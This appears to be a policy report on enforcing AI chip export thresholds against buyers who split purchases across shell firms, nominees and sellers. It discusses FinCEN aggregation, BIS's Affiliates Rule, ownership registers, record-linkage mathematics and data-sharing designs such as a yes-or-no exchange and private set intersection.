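The total also depends heavily on which schemes investigators found. The Super Micro case makes up more than half of it, and without that case the total would be about $464 million. Estimating all diversion would require measuring what investigators miss, for example by comparing the chips sold to a country with the chips running there.

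## When should separately incorporated firms be counted as one buyer?

Many people own several companies for ordinary reasons. Someone with a restaurant and a car wash may incorporate them separately so that a lawsuit against the restaurant doesn't endanger the car wash. A rule that combined all of one person's companies would often add up unrelated purchases. But if a rule never combined companies, a buyer could get a new allowance just by incorporating another company.

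When a bank handles cash deposits under FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), it presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. It drops that presumption if it finds that they don't operate separately. FinCEN's examples are companies with the same employees and address, and a company whose account repeatedly pays another company's expenses or the owner's personal expenses.

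In FinCEN's worked example, Company A and Company B have the same owner and address, and continually mix the money in their separate accounts. The bank knows this and has decided that they aren't independent. On the same day, an employee of Company A deposits $6,000 and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000. Neither deposit exceeds $10,000, but the bank has to treat both as made for one person. The total is $11,000, so the bank files a report that lists both companies.

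If the two companies had separate offices, staff and money, the bank would not have to report these deposits. Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank should not combine the deposits of companies it has found to be independent.

Once a bank decides that two companies belong together, it combines their deposits from then on. Including earlier deposits would rarely change anything under the cash rule, which counts only one day at a time. With a twelve-month window for chips, including earlier orders could change the total a lot. Suppose the threshold is 300 chips, and two firms order 250 each, one in February and the other in April. In May the seller discovers that they are the same business. If the count starts in May, the business can get another 299 chips without a license. If the count includes the earlier orders, the total is already 500.

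Banks make this judgment from information they get in the ordinary course of business, and account records show them a lot. A chip seller sees much less of its customers' finances, but it may notice similar things:

| Sign for a bank | Possible sign for a chip seller |
|---|---|
| The same employees work for both companies | The same person negotiates or signs for both companies |
| Both companies have the same address | Both orders go to the same address |
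| One company's account pays the other's expenses | One company pays the other's invoice |

A shared address is the weakest of these signs. Unrelated firms often use the same freight warehouse, rent space in the same data center or register at the same company-formation agent's office. In the Hong Kong network, one warehouse allegedly held chips belonging to at least two owners. One company paying another's invoice is a stronger sign, although a parent company may pay for a subsidiary that otherwise runs itself.

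Under the cash rule, a bank also adds up all the deposits one person brings in, even if they are for different people. This would work badly for chips because it would combine the orders of ten unrelated universities that use the same purchasing agent.

### Three tests on the same four firms

A rule could count firms as one buyer if they have a common owner, are under common control, or operate as one business. These tests can give quite different results for the same firms.

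In this invented example, the threshold is again 300 chips, and four firms order 250 each. An investor named Reed is connected to all four. One of the firms, Dogwood, has a nominee owner, meaning someone who holds shares in their own name for another person. The nominee is Reed's cousin.

| Firm | Reed's stake | Who decides what it buys | Office, staff and bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100% | Reed | Shared with Dogwood |
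| Birch | 60%, without votes | Its founder | Its own |
| Cedar | 20% | Reed, under a private agreement | Its own |
| Dogwood | None on paper, 100% through the cousin | Reed | Shared with Alder |

Alder, Cedar and Dogwood are buying for Reed, who plans to use their 750 chips together. Birch is buying for its own data center. An ideal rule would therefore count 750 chips for Reed and 250 for Birch.

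Under the ownership test below, firms count as one buyer if the same person owns at least half of each. Under the control test, they count as one if the same person can decide what each firm does, regardless of how much of it that person owns. The operation test combines firms that share staff, premises or money. FinCEN's guidance is closest to the operation test, although it covers companies known to have the same owner.

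| Test | If the seller knows everything | If the seller has only share registers and its own order records |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of at least 50% | Alder, Birch and Dogwood: 750 | Alder and Birch: 500 |
| Control | Alder, Cedar and Dogwood: 750 | No firms combined: 250 each |
| Operation as one business | Alder and Dogwood: 500 | Alder and Dogwood: 500 |

With full information, the ownership test gives the right total but combines the wrong firms. With only the paper records, it does worse, because it combines Alder with the one firm that isn't buying for Reed and leaves out Dogwood, which is effectively the same firm as Alder.

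A seller who knows who controls each firm can apply the control test correctly, but will miss any control that is hidden. Reed controls Cedar through a private agreement and Dogwood through an understanding with a relative, and neither arrangement is likely to appear in a share register.

Only the operation test catches Dogwood without anyone finding out who really owns it. The seller only has to notice that two customers pay from the same account. But this test is the easiest to avoid. Reed could rent an office and open a separate bank account for Dogwood, which would cost very little compared with an order for 250 H200s.

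Reed would find it harder to keep the chips apart, because training one large model on all 750 requires networking them together. A rule could treat that networking as operating as one business, much as BIS already counts linked data centers together toward its 12,000,000 TPP threshold. That version of the test would also catch Cedar, but usually only after the seller had delivered the chips.

A rule could combine firms that meet any of the three tests. With full information, the combined total would be 1,000 chips, including Birch's. With only the registers and order records, the total would be 750 and would leave out Cedar.

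It seems better to treat common ownership as a reason to ask questions than as proof that the firms are one buyer. The seller could then ask Birch who decides what it buys and where the chips will go, and count it separately if the answers were credible. This would keep FinCEN's idea that a common owner isn't enough reason to count firms together, but the seller would have to make inquiries that FinCEN doesn't expect of a bank.

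### Choosing a percentage

Lowering the ownership threshold to 20% would bring in Cedar, but also many firms whose investors have no say in what the firms buy. It would also put more firms in several groups at once. A firm can have only one owner with more than 50%, but up to two with at least 50%, four with at least 25%, or five with at least 20%.

The rule then needs to specify whose total includes the firm's chips. For example, two cloud companies might each order 150 chips and each own half of a joint venture that orders 200. If the joint venture's whole order counts toward each owner's total, both owners have 350 and are over the threshold. If half counts toward each, both have 250 and are under it. If the seller treats all three firms as one buyer, the total is 500, although nobody controls all three.

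Counting the whole order toward each owner is probably the safest way to prevent splitting. Counting by share would let Reed use less allowance by bringing in partners, who could be nominees. But whole-order counting would also make joint ventures use up more allowance, even when the two owners are competitors with no plan to pool their chips.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) but not currently in force, extends Entity List restrictions to companies based on who owns them. The list covers parties that BIS believes are involved in, or at significant risk of, activities against US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send a listed party the goods specified in its entry, which for some parties means everything subject to US export regulations.

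Before the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but they covered a legally distinct foreign subsidiary only if BIS listed it too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could keep creating new subsidiaries, each of which it would have to find and list. Under the rule, the restrictions automatically apply to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%. BIS copied this standard from the Treasury's sanctions office.

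The restrictions apply to a buyer when listed parties together own at least 50% of it. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%, which adds up to exactly 50%, so Company C is restricted. The stricter owner's terms apply to Company C, even if that owner has the smaller share.

The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. If Companies A and B together own half of Company C, and Company C owns half of Company D, the restrictions apply to Company D too, even though A and B have a combined indirect interest of only 25% in it. BIS doesn't multiply the percentages along the chain, so a listed party can't escape the rule by adding layers that are each at least half owned.

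A stake just under 50% doesn't trigger the restrictions, but BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a warning sign that calls for further checks. It also asked for public comments on whether to lower the 50% threshold.

The Affiliates Rule requires businesses to find out much more than FinCEN's guidance does. Exporters must determine who owns the other parties to a transaction, and can be liable for a violation even if they didn't know about it. If an exporter knows that a buyer has a listed owner but can't determine how much that owner holds, it must resolve the question, get a license or find a license exception that applies. Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank that knows two companies share an owner, but not whether they operate together, keeps treating them as separate.

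Under BIS's approach, a chip buyer gains nothing by keeping the size of an owner's stake vague. But the approach still depends on the exporter knowing that a listed owner exists, and a nominee can hide that.

BIS is more cautious about addresses. The Entity List includes some addresses as well as names, because company-secretarial firms or logistics companies there have been associated with a lot of diversion. But if an unlisted firm at such an address owns a subsidiary elsewhere, the Affiliates Rule does not extend the restrictions to that subsidiary. BIS reasons that the subsidiary may not pose the same risk.

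The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it six weeks later, on November 10, for one year. The Trump administration had promised the suspension as part of a trade deal with China, according to the law blog International Trade Insights. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027.

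BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the one-year suspension would reduce license applications by 245. That number is small, but it excludes the work of tracing the owners of all the customers who turn out not to need a license.

### Adding up owners and adding up firms

Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would not affect Reed, who isn't on any list. It adds up owners' stakes in a single firm to classify that firm, whereas a rule against split purchases has to count all the firms under one owner together.

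| | Affiliates Rule | Rule against splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | One buyer | One owner |
| Adds up | Listed parties' shares in that buyer | Chips ordered by all of the owner's firms |
| Example | 30% + 25% = 55% | 250 + 250 + 250 + 250 = 1,000 |
| Compares the total with | 50% | The quantity threshold |

If Reed were on the list, adding up the orders would usually be unnecessary, because Alder would be subject to the same license requirement as Reed. Where that requirement covers the chips, it applies from the first chip.

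A seller also needs different information for the two rules. Under the Affiliates Rule, it looks up the owners of one customer and compares them with a published list. To find a split purchase, it has to check whether those owners have other firms that also buy chips from it. A seller that recorded the owners of every customer could search its own files and find Reed listed as an owner of both Alder and Birch.

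BIS acknowledges that ownership structures can be opaque and that accurate data are hard to get in some countries. It points exporters to private screening companies, many of which already calculate ownership for the Treasury's sanctions rules. These companies could probably also search for shared owners, but like anyone else, they would have difficulty if the public record names a nominee.

### Ultimate parents

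In its chip rules, BIS also uses a company's ultimate parent to decide whether a buyer abroad counts as Chinese. The small-order exception, which was never enforced, used the ultimate parent to determine whose chips to add together.

An exporter finds a buyer's ultimate parent by tracing its ownership up to a company that has no parent. This works well for ordinary corporate groups. If a cloud company buys through four subsidiaries, all four lead to the same parent, even through several holding companies. Each buyer normally has only one ultimate parent, so most groups don't overlap, although a joint venture with two equal owners is hard to assign to one group.

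The test may work less well when the owner is an individual. Reed owns Alder directly, with no company above it. If only a company can be a parent, then Alder and every other firm Reed owns directly would each be its own ultimate parent and get its own allowance. A counting rule can avoid this by including individuals who own or control several firms.

The two uses of the test also require different information. An exporter checking whether a buyer is Chinese needs to know only where the top company is based, but an exporter counting how many chips a group has bought needs to know exactly which group the buyer belongs to. An honest but incomplete answer, such as "the parent is in Singapore", may settle the first question but not the second.

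### Ownership records for US companies

In January 2021, Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners are. According to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), these are individuals who either exercise substantial control over a company or own or control at least 25% of it. If Reed's four firms were US companies and reported truthfully, all four, including Cedar and Dogwood, would list Reed as a beneficial owner.

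Beneficial ownership reporting began in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). After lawsuits and nationwide injunctions, the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against US companies in March 2025, and FinCEN exempted them later that month. In August 2026, the Treasury announced that the exemption would be permanent (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*).

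Only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report their beneficial owners, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. FinCEN estimates there are about 28,000 such companies, according to Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. That is about one for every 1,200 US companies that no longer report. Only around 13,000 of the foreign companies, less than half, had filed by the end of 2025.

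FinCEN also plans to delete the information US persons have already reported. It intends to identify them by documents such as US passports and driver's licenses and remove their information all at once. McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) explains that the deletion also covers US companies that no longer have to report. Losing the company records could matter more for chip controls, because a US company's record may show that its owner is foreign.

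#### The government's reasons

The Treasury's main argument is cost. Aschettino reports that FinCEN estimated the original rule would cost $21.7 billion in the first year and about $3.3 billion a year after that. Divided among 33 million companies, that is about $660 each in the first year and $100 a year afterward. The Treasury now considers its earlier rule "inadequately appreciative of business burden", as quoted in Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026).

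The Treasury also argues that the great majority of these companies are legitimate and that investigators have other ways to learn who owns them. They can use subpoenas, and banks must still ask most corporate customers about their owners. The Treasury kept some reporting requirements for foreign companies because it considers them a greater risk. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed to the exemption in writing, as the Act requires.

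FinCEN's reasons for deleting the data are privacy, information security and public trust. It sees little justification for keeping information it would no longer collect.

#### The critics' reply

Critics argue that a foreigner who wants to stay anonymous can simply form a US company. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against financial secrecy, makes this point in *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*. It also quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association, who says prosecutors have lost an indispensable tool.

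This objection is strong for split purchases. An organizer who needs four shell firms can choose where to incorporate them, and will avoid any type of company that has to name its owner. A reporting requirement that covers only foreign companies therefore mainly catches people who didn't mind reporting or didn't think to form a US company.

GAO also doubts that other records can supply the missing ownership information. Most states require companies to file reports, but the officers or managers named in them may not own or control the company, and the required information varies by state. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to address the risks from the exemption, but the Treasury disagreed.

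Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) cites a drug trafficking group that used front companies in Massachusetts to receive and redistribute fentanyl. The case shows that traffickers use US companies, but not that the register would have exposed them, since people willing to sell fentanyl may also be willing to file a false report. A false report can still be useful to prosecutors, but it doesn't help a seller recognize the buyer.

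#### The lawsuit over the rule

In late October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) argues that FinCEN has made the law nearly useless by exempting 99.9% of businesses. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that the states have also asked the court to stop the deletion while the case is pending, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting.

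The challenge to the deletion may have the stronger legal basis. The Act allows the Treasury to exempt kinds of companies from reporting if it makes certain findings. But the Act also requires FinCEN to keep a company's ownership information for at least five years after the company ends, as the lawyer David Lopez-Kurtz points out in *Shall Be Maintained*. FinCEN's rule doesn't mention that requirement. If the states win on the exemption after FinCEN has deleted the data, companies might have to report again, but the old records would be gone.

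The Corporate Transparency Act is still law, so a later administration could restore reporting with a new rule. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to take up two cases against the Act.

#### What chip sellers could have learned from the register

A complete US register would have been of limited use to chip sellers because the database was confidential and Congress built it mainly for law enforcement. Even within government, FinCEN had started by giving access to a few pilot agencies, and in March 2026 it was still working on procedures for a second phase that might admit more, according to GAO.

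The register would probably have helped little in the smuggling cases, because sellers who knew the owner's name still wouldn't have known where the chips were going. It would help more if one hidden owner had set up several US companies that each bought a small number of chips.

Banks are now the best source of ownership information on US companies. They have to identify a corporate customer's beneficial owners when it first opens an account. Since February 2026, they have had to repeat this for later accounts only if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer or if their own risk procedures call for it. So a bank may know that Alder and Birch have the same owner while the chip seller does not.

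A chip seller could ask its customers for the same information. The Treasury's cost argument would be much weaker in this case, because only companies that buy AI chips would have to answer, not 33 million small businesses. At $660 each, 10,000 chip buyers would spend $6.6 million in total. But the seller would have to rely on its customers' answers unless it had a register or a bank to check them against.

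### Singapore's register

Most foreign buyers of AI chips would not have appeared in the US register anyway, because even the original rule covered a foreign company only if it registered to do business in the United States. For the others, a seller depends on records in the buyer's own country.

Singapore matters because BIS considers it one of the places from which chips are likely to be diverted. The country has a central register of controllers, the people who own or control companies there. Since June 2025, every new company has also had to keep its own register from the day it is incorporated, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2025). Each year, the controllers must sign and date a statement confirming that the information is accurate.

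According to the corporate services firm Mercator, new companies in Singapore must send the registrar information about their controllers and nominees on the day they incorporate, and existing companies had until the end of 2025 to report their nominee directors and shareholders. If Dogwood were a Singapore company and followed these rules, it would declare Reed's cousin as a nominee and Reed as the controller. A search for Reed's name would then find Dogwood as well as Alder.

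Companies now have seven calendar days to update a controller's details, up from two business days, so a change in a buyer's ownership can stay off the register a little longer. To catch such a change, a seller could check who owns the buyer when it accepts the order and again before shipping.

The best available figure on compliance is the Singapore government's own. In a response published by the OECD, it reported that 91% of companies had met the central register's filing requirements as of December 2024, before the stricter rules took effect. Compliance was far lower for the US register of foreign companies, where fewer than half had filed.

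But a filing rate doesn't show how many filings are true. Dogwood could file on time every year and name the cousin as its real owner. The missing 9% may also matter disproportionately, since a company set up for a few hidden purchases has more reason than most to stay out of the register. Measuring accuracy would require checking a random sample of companies against evidence, such as bank payments, of who funded and controlled them.

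A seller that fully trusts the register could be worse off than one that has no register. If Alder's entry names Reed and Dogwood's names the cousin, the seller has an official record that the firms have different owners, and it might ignore the fact that both pay from the same account. The register is more useful when treated as one piece of evidence, and a conflict between the named owner and the source of the money is a good reason to look further.

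Reed could also spread the firms across countries. If Alder were in Singapore and Dogwood in Malaysia, Singapore's register would show who controls Alder but would normally have no entry for Dogwood. The seller would have to look up Dogwood in Malaysia's register, which uses that country's definition of an owner and might list Reed under a different spelling.

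## How could records from several chip sellers be joined to find one buyer?

Suppose a buyer needs a license to buy 300 or more AI chips in any twelve-month period, counted across all sellers. Suppose also that five firms place six orders with three sellers.

| Firm | Orders | Named owner | Delivery site | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 180 from Seller A, 180 from Seller B | Marsh | Mill Lane | Kestrel |
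| Linnet | 260 from Seller C | Marsh | Park Road | Orbit Trading |
| Merlin | 240 from Seller A | Cole | Dock Road | Orbit Trading |
| Osprey | 250 from Seller B | Dunn | Dock Road | Osprey |
| Plover | 200 from Seller C | Ekman | Dock Road | Plover |

Kestrel, Linnet, Merlin and Osprey all buy chips for Marsh, and Cole and Dunn are nominee owners. Marsh gets 1,110 chips in total. Plover is an independent company that rents space in the same Dock Road data center as Merlin and Osprey. All five firms use the same large freight agent.

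Every customer buys fewer than 300 chips from each seller. Marsh has also made sure that related firms buy from different sellers. Seller A supplies Kestrel and Merlin, which have different owners, sites and payers on paper, and the same is true of the two customers at each of the other sellers. A seller could therefore study its own records and find nothing wrong.

If the sellers pool their orders, what they find depends on how they group them.

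| Orders grouped by | Largest group | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Kestrel | 360 |
| Payer | Linnet and Merlin | 500 |
| Named owner | Kestrel and Linnet | 620 |
| Delivery site | Merlin, Osprey and Plover | 690 |
| Freight agent | All five firms and the agent's other customers | At least 1,310 |

Grouping by name catches only Kestrel, which used the same name at two sellers. Marsh could have avoided this match by setting up one more firm. Grouping by delivery site gives a higher total, but 200 of those chips are Plover's.

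Marsh's four firms form a chain. Kestrel and Linnet share an owner, Linnet and Merlin share a payer, and Merlin and Osprey share a site. To find all four, someone needs a record of the owner, payer and site for every order.

All five firms use the same freight agent, but a large agent also ships for hundreds of honest buyers. Sharing a small agent would be better evidence that the firms are a single buyer.

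### Linking the records

Record linkage means deciding whether entries in different records refer to the same person or firm. The sellers have to decide both whether "Kestrel Pte. Ltd." at Seller A is the same company as "KESTREL PTE LIMITED" at Seller B and whether Kestrel and Linnet, which are different companies, are buying for the same person. Statisticians developed the standard method for the first question, but the arithmetic also works for the second.

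The sellers start by standardizing their entries. They put names in one alphabet, expand abbreviations, write addresses in one format and convert server counts into chip counts. A common company number makes this much easier. *Project Aurora* (Bank for International Settlements, 2023), a study of how banks could detect money laundering together, suggests using the legal entity identifier, a standard code for companies. This code would show whether the two Kestrels are the same company, but Marsh's four firms would have four different codes.

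Next, they choose which entries to compare. With 10,000 buyers there are nearly 50 million possible pairs. Blocking means comparing only entries that share a detail, such as a postcode. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) explains that this saves computing time and can make the matching more accurate, though mistakes in blocking can carry through to the result. If the sellers block by country, they will never compare a firm in Singapore with one in Malaysia. They can reduce the risk by blocking several times, once by payer, once by owner and once by site.

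They then compare each pair field by field. Exact comparison would fail to match misspelled entries, so *Supervised Negative Binomial Classifier for Probabilistic Record Linkage* (2019) describes using a measure such as edit distance, the number of single-letter changes that turn one entry into another. "Merlin" and "Merlyn" are one change apart. The comparison produces a list of agreements and disagreements for each pair; Linnet and Merlin agree on payer and freight agent but disagree on owner and site.

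#### Weighing the matches

Some matching fields are much stronger evidence than others. The usual way to weigh them comes from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) describes the method in terms of two probabilities, m and u. Here, m is the chance that a field agrees if two firms are buying for the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees if they aren't. The values in the table are invented.

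| Field | m | u | Factor if it agrees, m/u | Factor if it disagrees, (1 − m)/(1 − u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | 40% | 0.002% | 20,000 | 0.6 |
| Payer | 40% | 0.001% | 40,000 | 0.6 |
| Delivery site | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 |
| Freight agent | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |

Multiplying the factors gives the weight for a pair:

- Linnet and Merlin (same payer and agent): 0.6 × 40,000 × 0.5 × 12 = 144,000
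- Kestrel and Linnet (same owner and agent): 20,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 12 = 72,000
- Merlin and Osprey (same site and agent): 0.6 × 0.6 × 500 × 12 = 2,160
- Merlin and Plover (same site and agent): also 2,160

The method can't tell Osprey, which is buying for Marsh, from Plover, which isn't, because the records give the same evidence about both.

Even a weight of 144,000 doesn't prove that Linnet and Merlin are buying for the same person. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 buyers are splitting purchases, in groups of four. Each of the 25 groups contains six pairs, so 150 of the nearly 50 million possible pairs are true pairs, meaning both buyers are buying for the same person. Before anyone looks at the fields, the odds against a given pair being a true one are about 333,000 to 1. A weight of 144,000 raises the chance for Linnet and Merlin to about 30%. The chance is about 18% for Kestrel and Linnet, and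 under 1% for Merlin and Osprey.

Fellegi and Sunter's method therefore uses two cut-offs. It treats pairs above the upper one as links and pairs below the lower one as non-links. People check the pairs in between, a step that *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) calls clerical review. The error rates users will accept determine the cut-offs. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) notes that no other rule achieves the same error rates while leaving fewer pairs to check.

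With cut-offs of 1,000 and 1 million, all the pairs listed above would go to a reviewer, along with about 4,000 unrelated pairs. About 2,500 of those would be included only because they share a site and freight agent. Raising the lower cut-off to 2,200 would remove them, but it would also remove Osprey's only link to Merlin. Reviewers could save more work by first setting aside pairs whose orders could not add up to 300 chips, even with those of other linked firms.

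Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields are independent, but a parent company often both owns its subsidiaries and pays their bills. Two honest subsidiaries with the same owner, payer and freight agent would get a weight of nearly 5 billion, because the method counts their shared parent twice, as owner and as payer. The method also scores each pair separately, although evidence linking Kestrel to Linnet and Linnet to Merlin should make a link between Kestrel and Merlin more likely.

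The values of m are also hard to estimate, because the sellers would need many known split purchases, and prosecutors haven't yet described any involving AI chips. The sellers can estimate u from their ordinary records, because almost all pairs are unrelated.

#### Grouping the firms

The last step is to join linked pairs into groups and add up their orders. If reviewers confirm the three true links, the group has 1,110 chips. If they also accept Plover's links, it has 1,310, and Plover could need a license because of its neighbors' orders. Sharing a busy data center could link hundreds of firms this way.

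A more cautious rule would let a shared site support a link but never create one. That would leave out Osprey as well as Plover, but Kestrel, Linnet and Merlin together have 860 chips, still almost three times the limit. The seller doesn't need to find every firm in a large group to see that it is over the limit. A buyer who wanted only 320 chips would be much easier to miss.

### How much does joining records help?

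The best evidence comes from banking. Project Aurora tested several ways to detect money laundering planted in artificial payment data, including smurfing, which splits cash into deposits below the reporting threshold. It compared what each bank could detect alone with what someone could detect from all payments in one country or in several.

In the test, ordinary rules applied to a single bank's data found at most 25% of the launderers. The best machine-learning model, which looked at networks of payments across countries, found about 80%. Only part of that improvement came from pooling the data, because machine-learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did even when each bank worked alone.

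Real chip orders would probably be harder to link. Aurora's data had no missing fields, every bank used the same format, and the strongest models learned from correctly labeled examples. Its launderers followed patterns the designers had written and didn't adapt to the detection system. The study is good evidence that a wider view reveals connections that one institution can't see, but the 80% figure is a poor guide to how many split purchases a chip exchange would find.

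### Orders just under the limit

Attempts to stay under a threshold can show up in order sizes even if nobody links any firms. If some buyers try to stay under 300 chips, there will be more orders just below 300 than otherwise expected, and fewer just above.

Suppose all orders are for eight-chip servers. In the year before the limit takes effect, sellers get 50 orders for 35 to 37 servers (280 to 296 chips) and 46 for 38 to 40 servers (304 to 320 chips). The next year, they get 100 of the smaller orders and 20 of the larger. Chance would usually move a count of 50 by about 7 either way, so an increase of 50 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

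There are 26 orders missing from just above the limit, which suggests that about half of the 50 extra orders came from buyers who wanted slightly more and settled for 296 chips. The rest could be pieces of much larger orders that buyers split, or large orders that they cut back.

The packaging can also create a false excess. Three possible server order sizes fall between 280 and 299 chips (280, 288 and 296), but only two fall between 260 and 279, and two between 300 and 319. Someone who sorted orders into bands of 20 chips would therefore expect 50% more orders in the middle band than in either neighboring band, even if every buyer ignored the limit. Bands of 24 chips avoid the problem because each contains three possible order sizes.

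This sign is better for measuring how common avoidance is than for finding a particular buyer. Aurora's models still used it for individual accounts, with the sum of the squared distances from the threshold as one of their inputs. Three orders of 296 chips would score 3 × 4² = 48, which is suspiciously low. Marsh's five orders of 180 to 260 chips would score 36,500. A buyer can defeat this test by choosing less obvious order sizes.

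### How many warnings would be right?

Suppose the sellers' system checks 10,000 buyers, 100 of whom belong to groups that split purchases. It flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. This produces 90 true flags and 198 false ones, so only 31% of the flags are right.

The table shows what changes this result. The second check, which might involve asking for bank records and a lease, confirms 90% of the true flags. It clears 90% of the false flags if it uses new evidence, but only 50% if it relies partly on the same evidence as the first check.

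| Situation | True flags | False flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| First check only, with 10 splitters instead of 100 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| First check with 80% fewer false flags | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Second check with new evidence | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| Second check that partly repeats the first | 81 | 99 | 45% |

The second check works well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the system flags Plover because of its address, a reviewer who only confirms that address learns nothing new. Asking who paid for the chips and who is using them would clear Plover. The second check also wrongly clears some real splitters, so the system now misses 19 of the 100 instead of 10.

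In Aurora's best result, banks that pooled their data under privacy protection raised 80% fewer false flags than separate banks using ordinary rules. Chip sellers shouldn't count on matching that. They also don't know how many of their buyers are splitting purchases, and the second row of the table shows how much that number matters.

### Reports to a government agency

The simplest design is for every seller to report its orders to BIS, which then links them. BIS already gets some information of this kind. It designed its January 2025 rule for chip foundries partly to improve reporting on newer customers, and *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, mentions quarterly reports under that rule.

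BIS could compare all six orders in readable form, and its staff could review doubtful links such as Plover's. It could also compare the orders with license applications and intelligence that no seller has.

Sending reports only to the government would limit the competition-law problem, because sellers wouldn't learn each other's customers or quantities. Rivals who have that information can more easily divide up the market or avoid undercutting each other.

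But the government might not keep the reports secret. On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from NVIDIA's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history, so such releases are rare, but a seller now has reason to expect that a full list of its customers could become public.

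BIS may also lack the means to use the reports, since its staff would need time to review the links found in a database of orders. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes the agency as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that this wouldn't fully close the gap.

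Foreign sellers are harder to include. In a summary written before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a transfer between them. It suggested threatening to cut off US supplies to companies that refused, and warned that allies would probably object to the surveillance. BIS already claims authority over advanced chips worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the agency kept that authority when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Routine reporting would therefore be the new element, and foreign governments may resist it more than occasional license requirements.

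### An exchange that answers yes or no

In the second design, an independent company holds the records. Before accepting an order, a seller sends the company the buyer's details and the number of chips. The company tells the seller only whether the order would bring the buyer's group to 300 chips or more. NPLEx gives pharmacies a similar answer, though it doesn't try to link different people.

The exchange should count an order as soon as a seller accepts it and remove it if the buyer cancels. Otherwise a buyer could place several orders before any chips arrived, which was the weakness in BIS's small-order exception.

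A yes-or-no answer reveals less than a customer list, but a dishonest seller could still find the exact total for any rival's customer under the limit with nine questions or fewer. It could pretend that the customer wanted 150 chips, then 75 or 225 depending on the answer, and so on. The exchange could prevent most of this by keeping a log, requiring a signed order with each question and penalizing sellers whose orders never lead to a sale.

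Competition lawyers would probably prefer this to direct sharing, since no seller is meant to learn another's quantities or prices. They might still worry about rivals agreeing on when to refuse a customer. That concern would be weaker if a law, not the sellers, set both the limit and what a seller must do when a buyer reaches it.

An exchange could include foreign sellers by contract. Convergence Analysis put NVIDIA's and AMD's combined share of the high-end AI chip market at more than 95%. If those two companies supplied only server makers and distributors that used the exchange, most foreign sellers would have a strong reason to join, even where BIS couldn't easily make them report. But this would give the two companies even more influence over their customers, and a foreign government might forbid its firms to send customer data abroad.

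The exchange may not need much data. In a later project, the Bank for International Settlements looked for crime patterns in retail payments using as few data points as possible. For chips, the exchange would need the quantity and enough detail about the firm, owner, payer and site to link purchases, but not the price.

### Encrypted matching between sellers

In the third design, sellers use private set intersection instead of a central list to find entries that appear in both of their records. In one common version, each seller scrambles its entries with its own secret key, sends them to the other seller, and uses the same key to scramble the entries it receives. The order of the two scramblings doesn't affect the result, so an entry in both sellers' records ends up with the same code. Entries in only one seller's records stay unreadable to the other.

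Sellers A and B would find that both supply Kestrel and deliver to Dock Road. A and C would find Marsh, Orbit Trading and Dock Road in common, and B and C would find Marsh and Dock Road. The three sellers would then have every link in the chain, but not the total. They could calculate that with secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a result from their combined data without showing each other the figures.

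Ordinary scrambling turns "Dock Road" and "Dock Rd" into different codes, so a small difference in spelling can hide a match. The sellers have to standardize their entries in exactly the same way before scrambling them. Doubtful links are also difficult to review if nobody may see both entries, and someone needs to see both in Plover's case, which involves 200 chips.

Project Aurora tried fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but found it unfeasible because the encrypted payments took up too much space. Size may be less of a problem for chip orders, which are far fewer than bank payments. The project didn't test private set intersection or secure multi-party computation.

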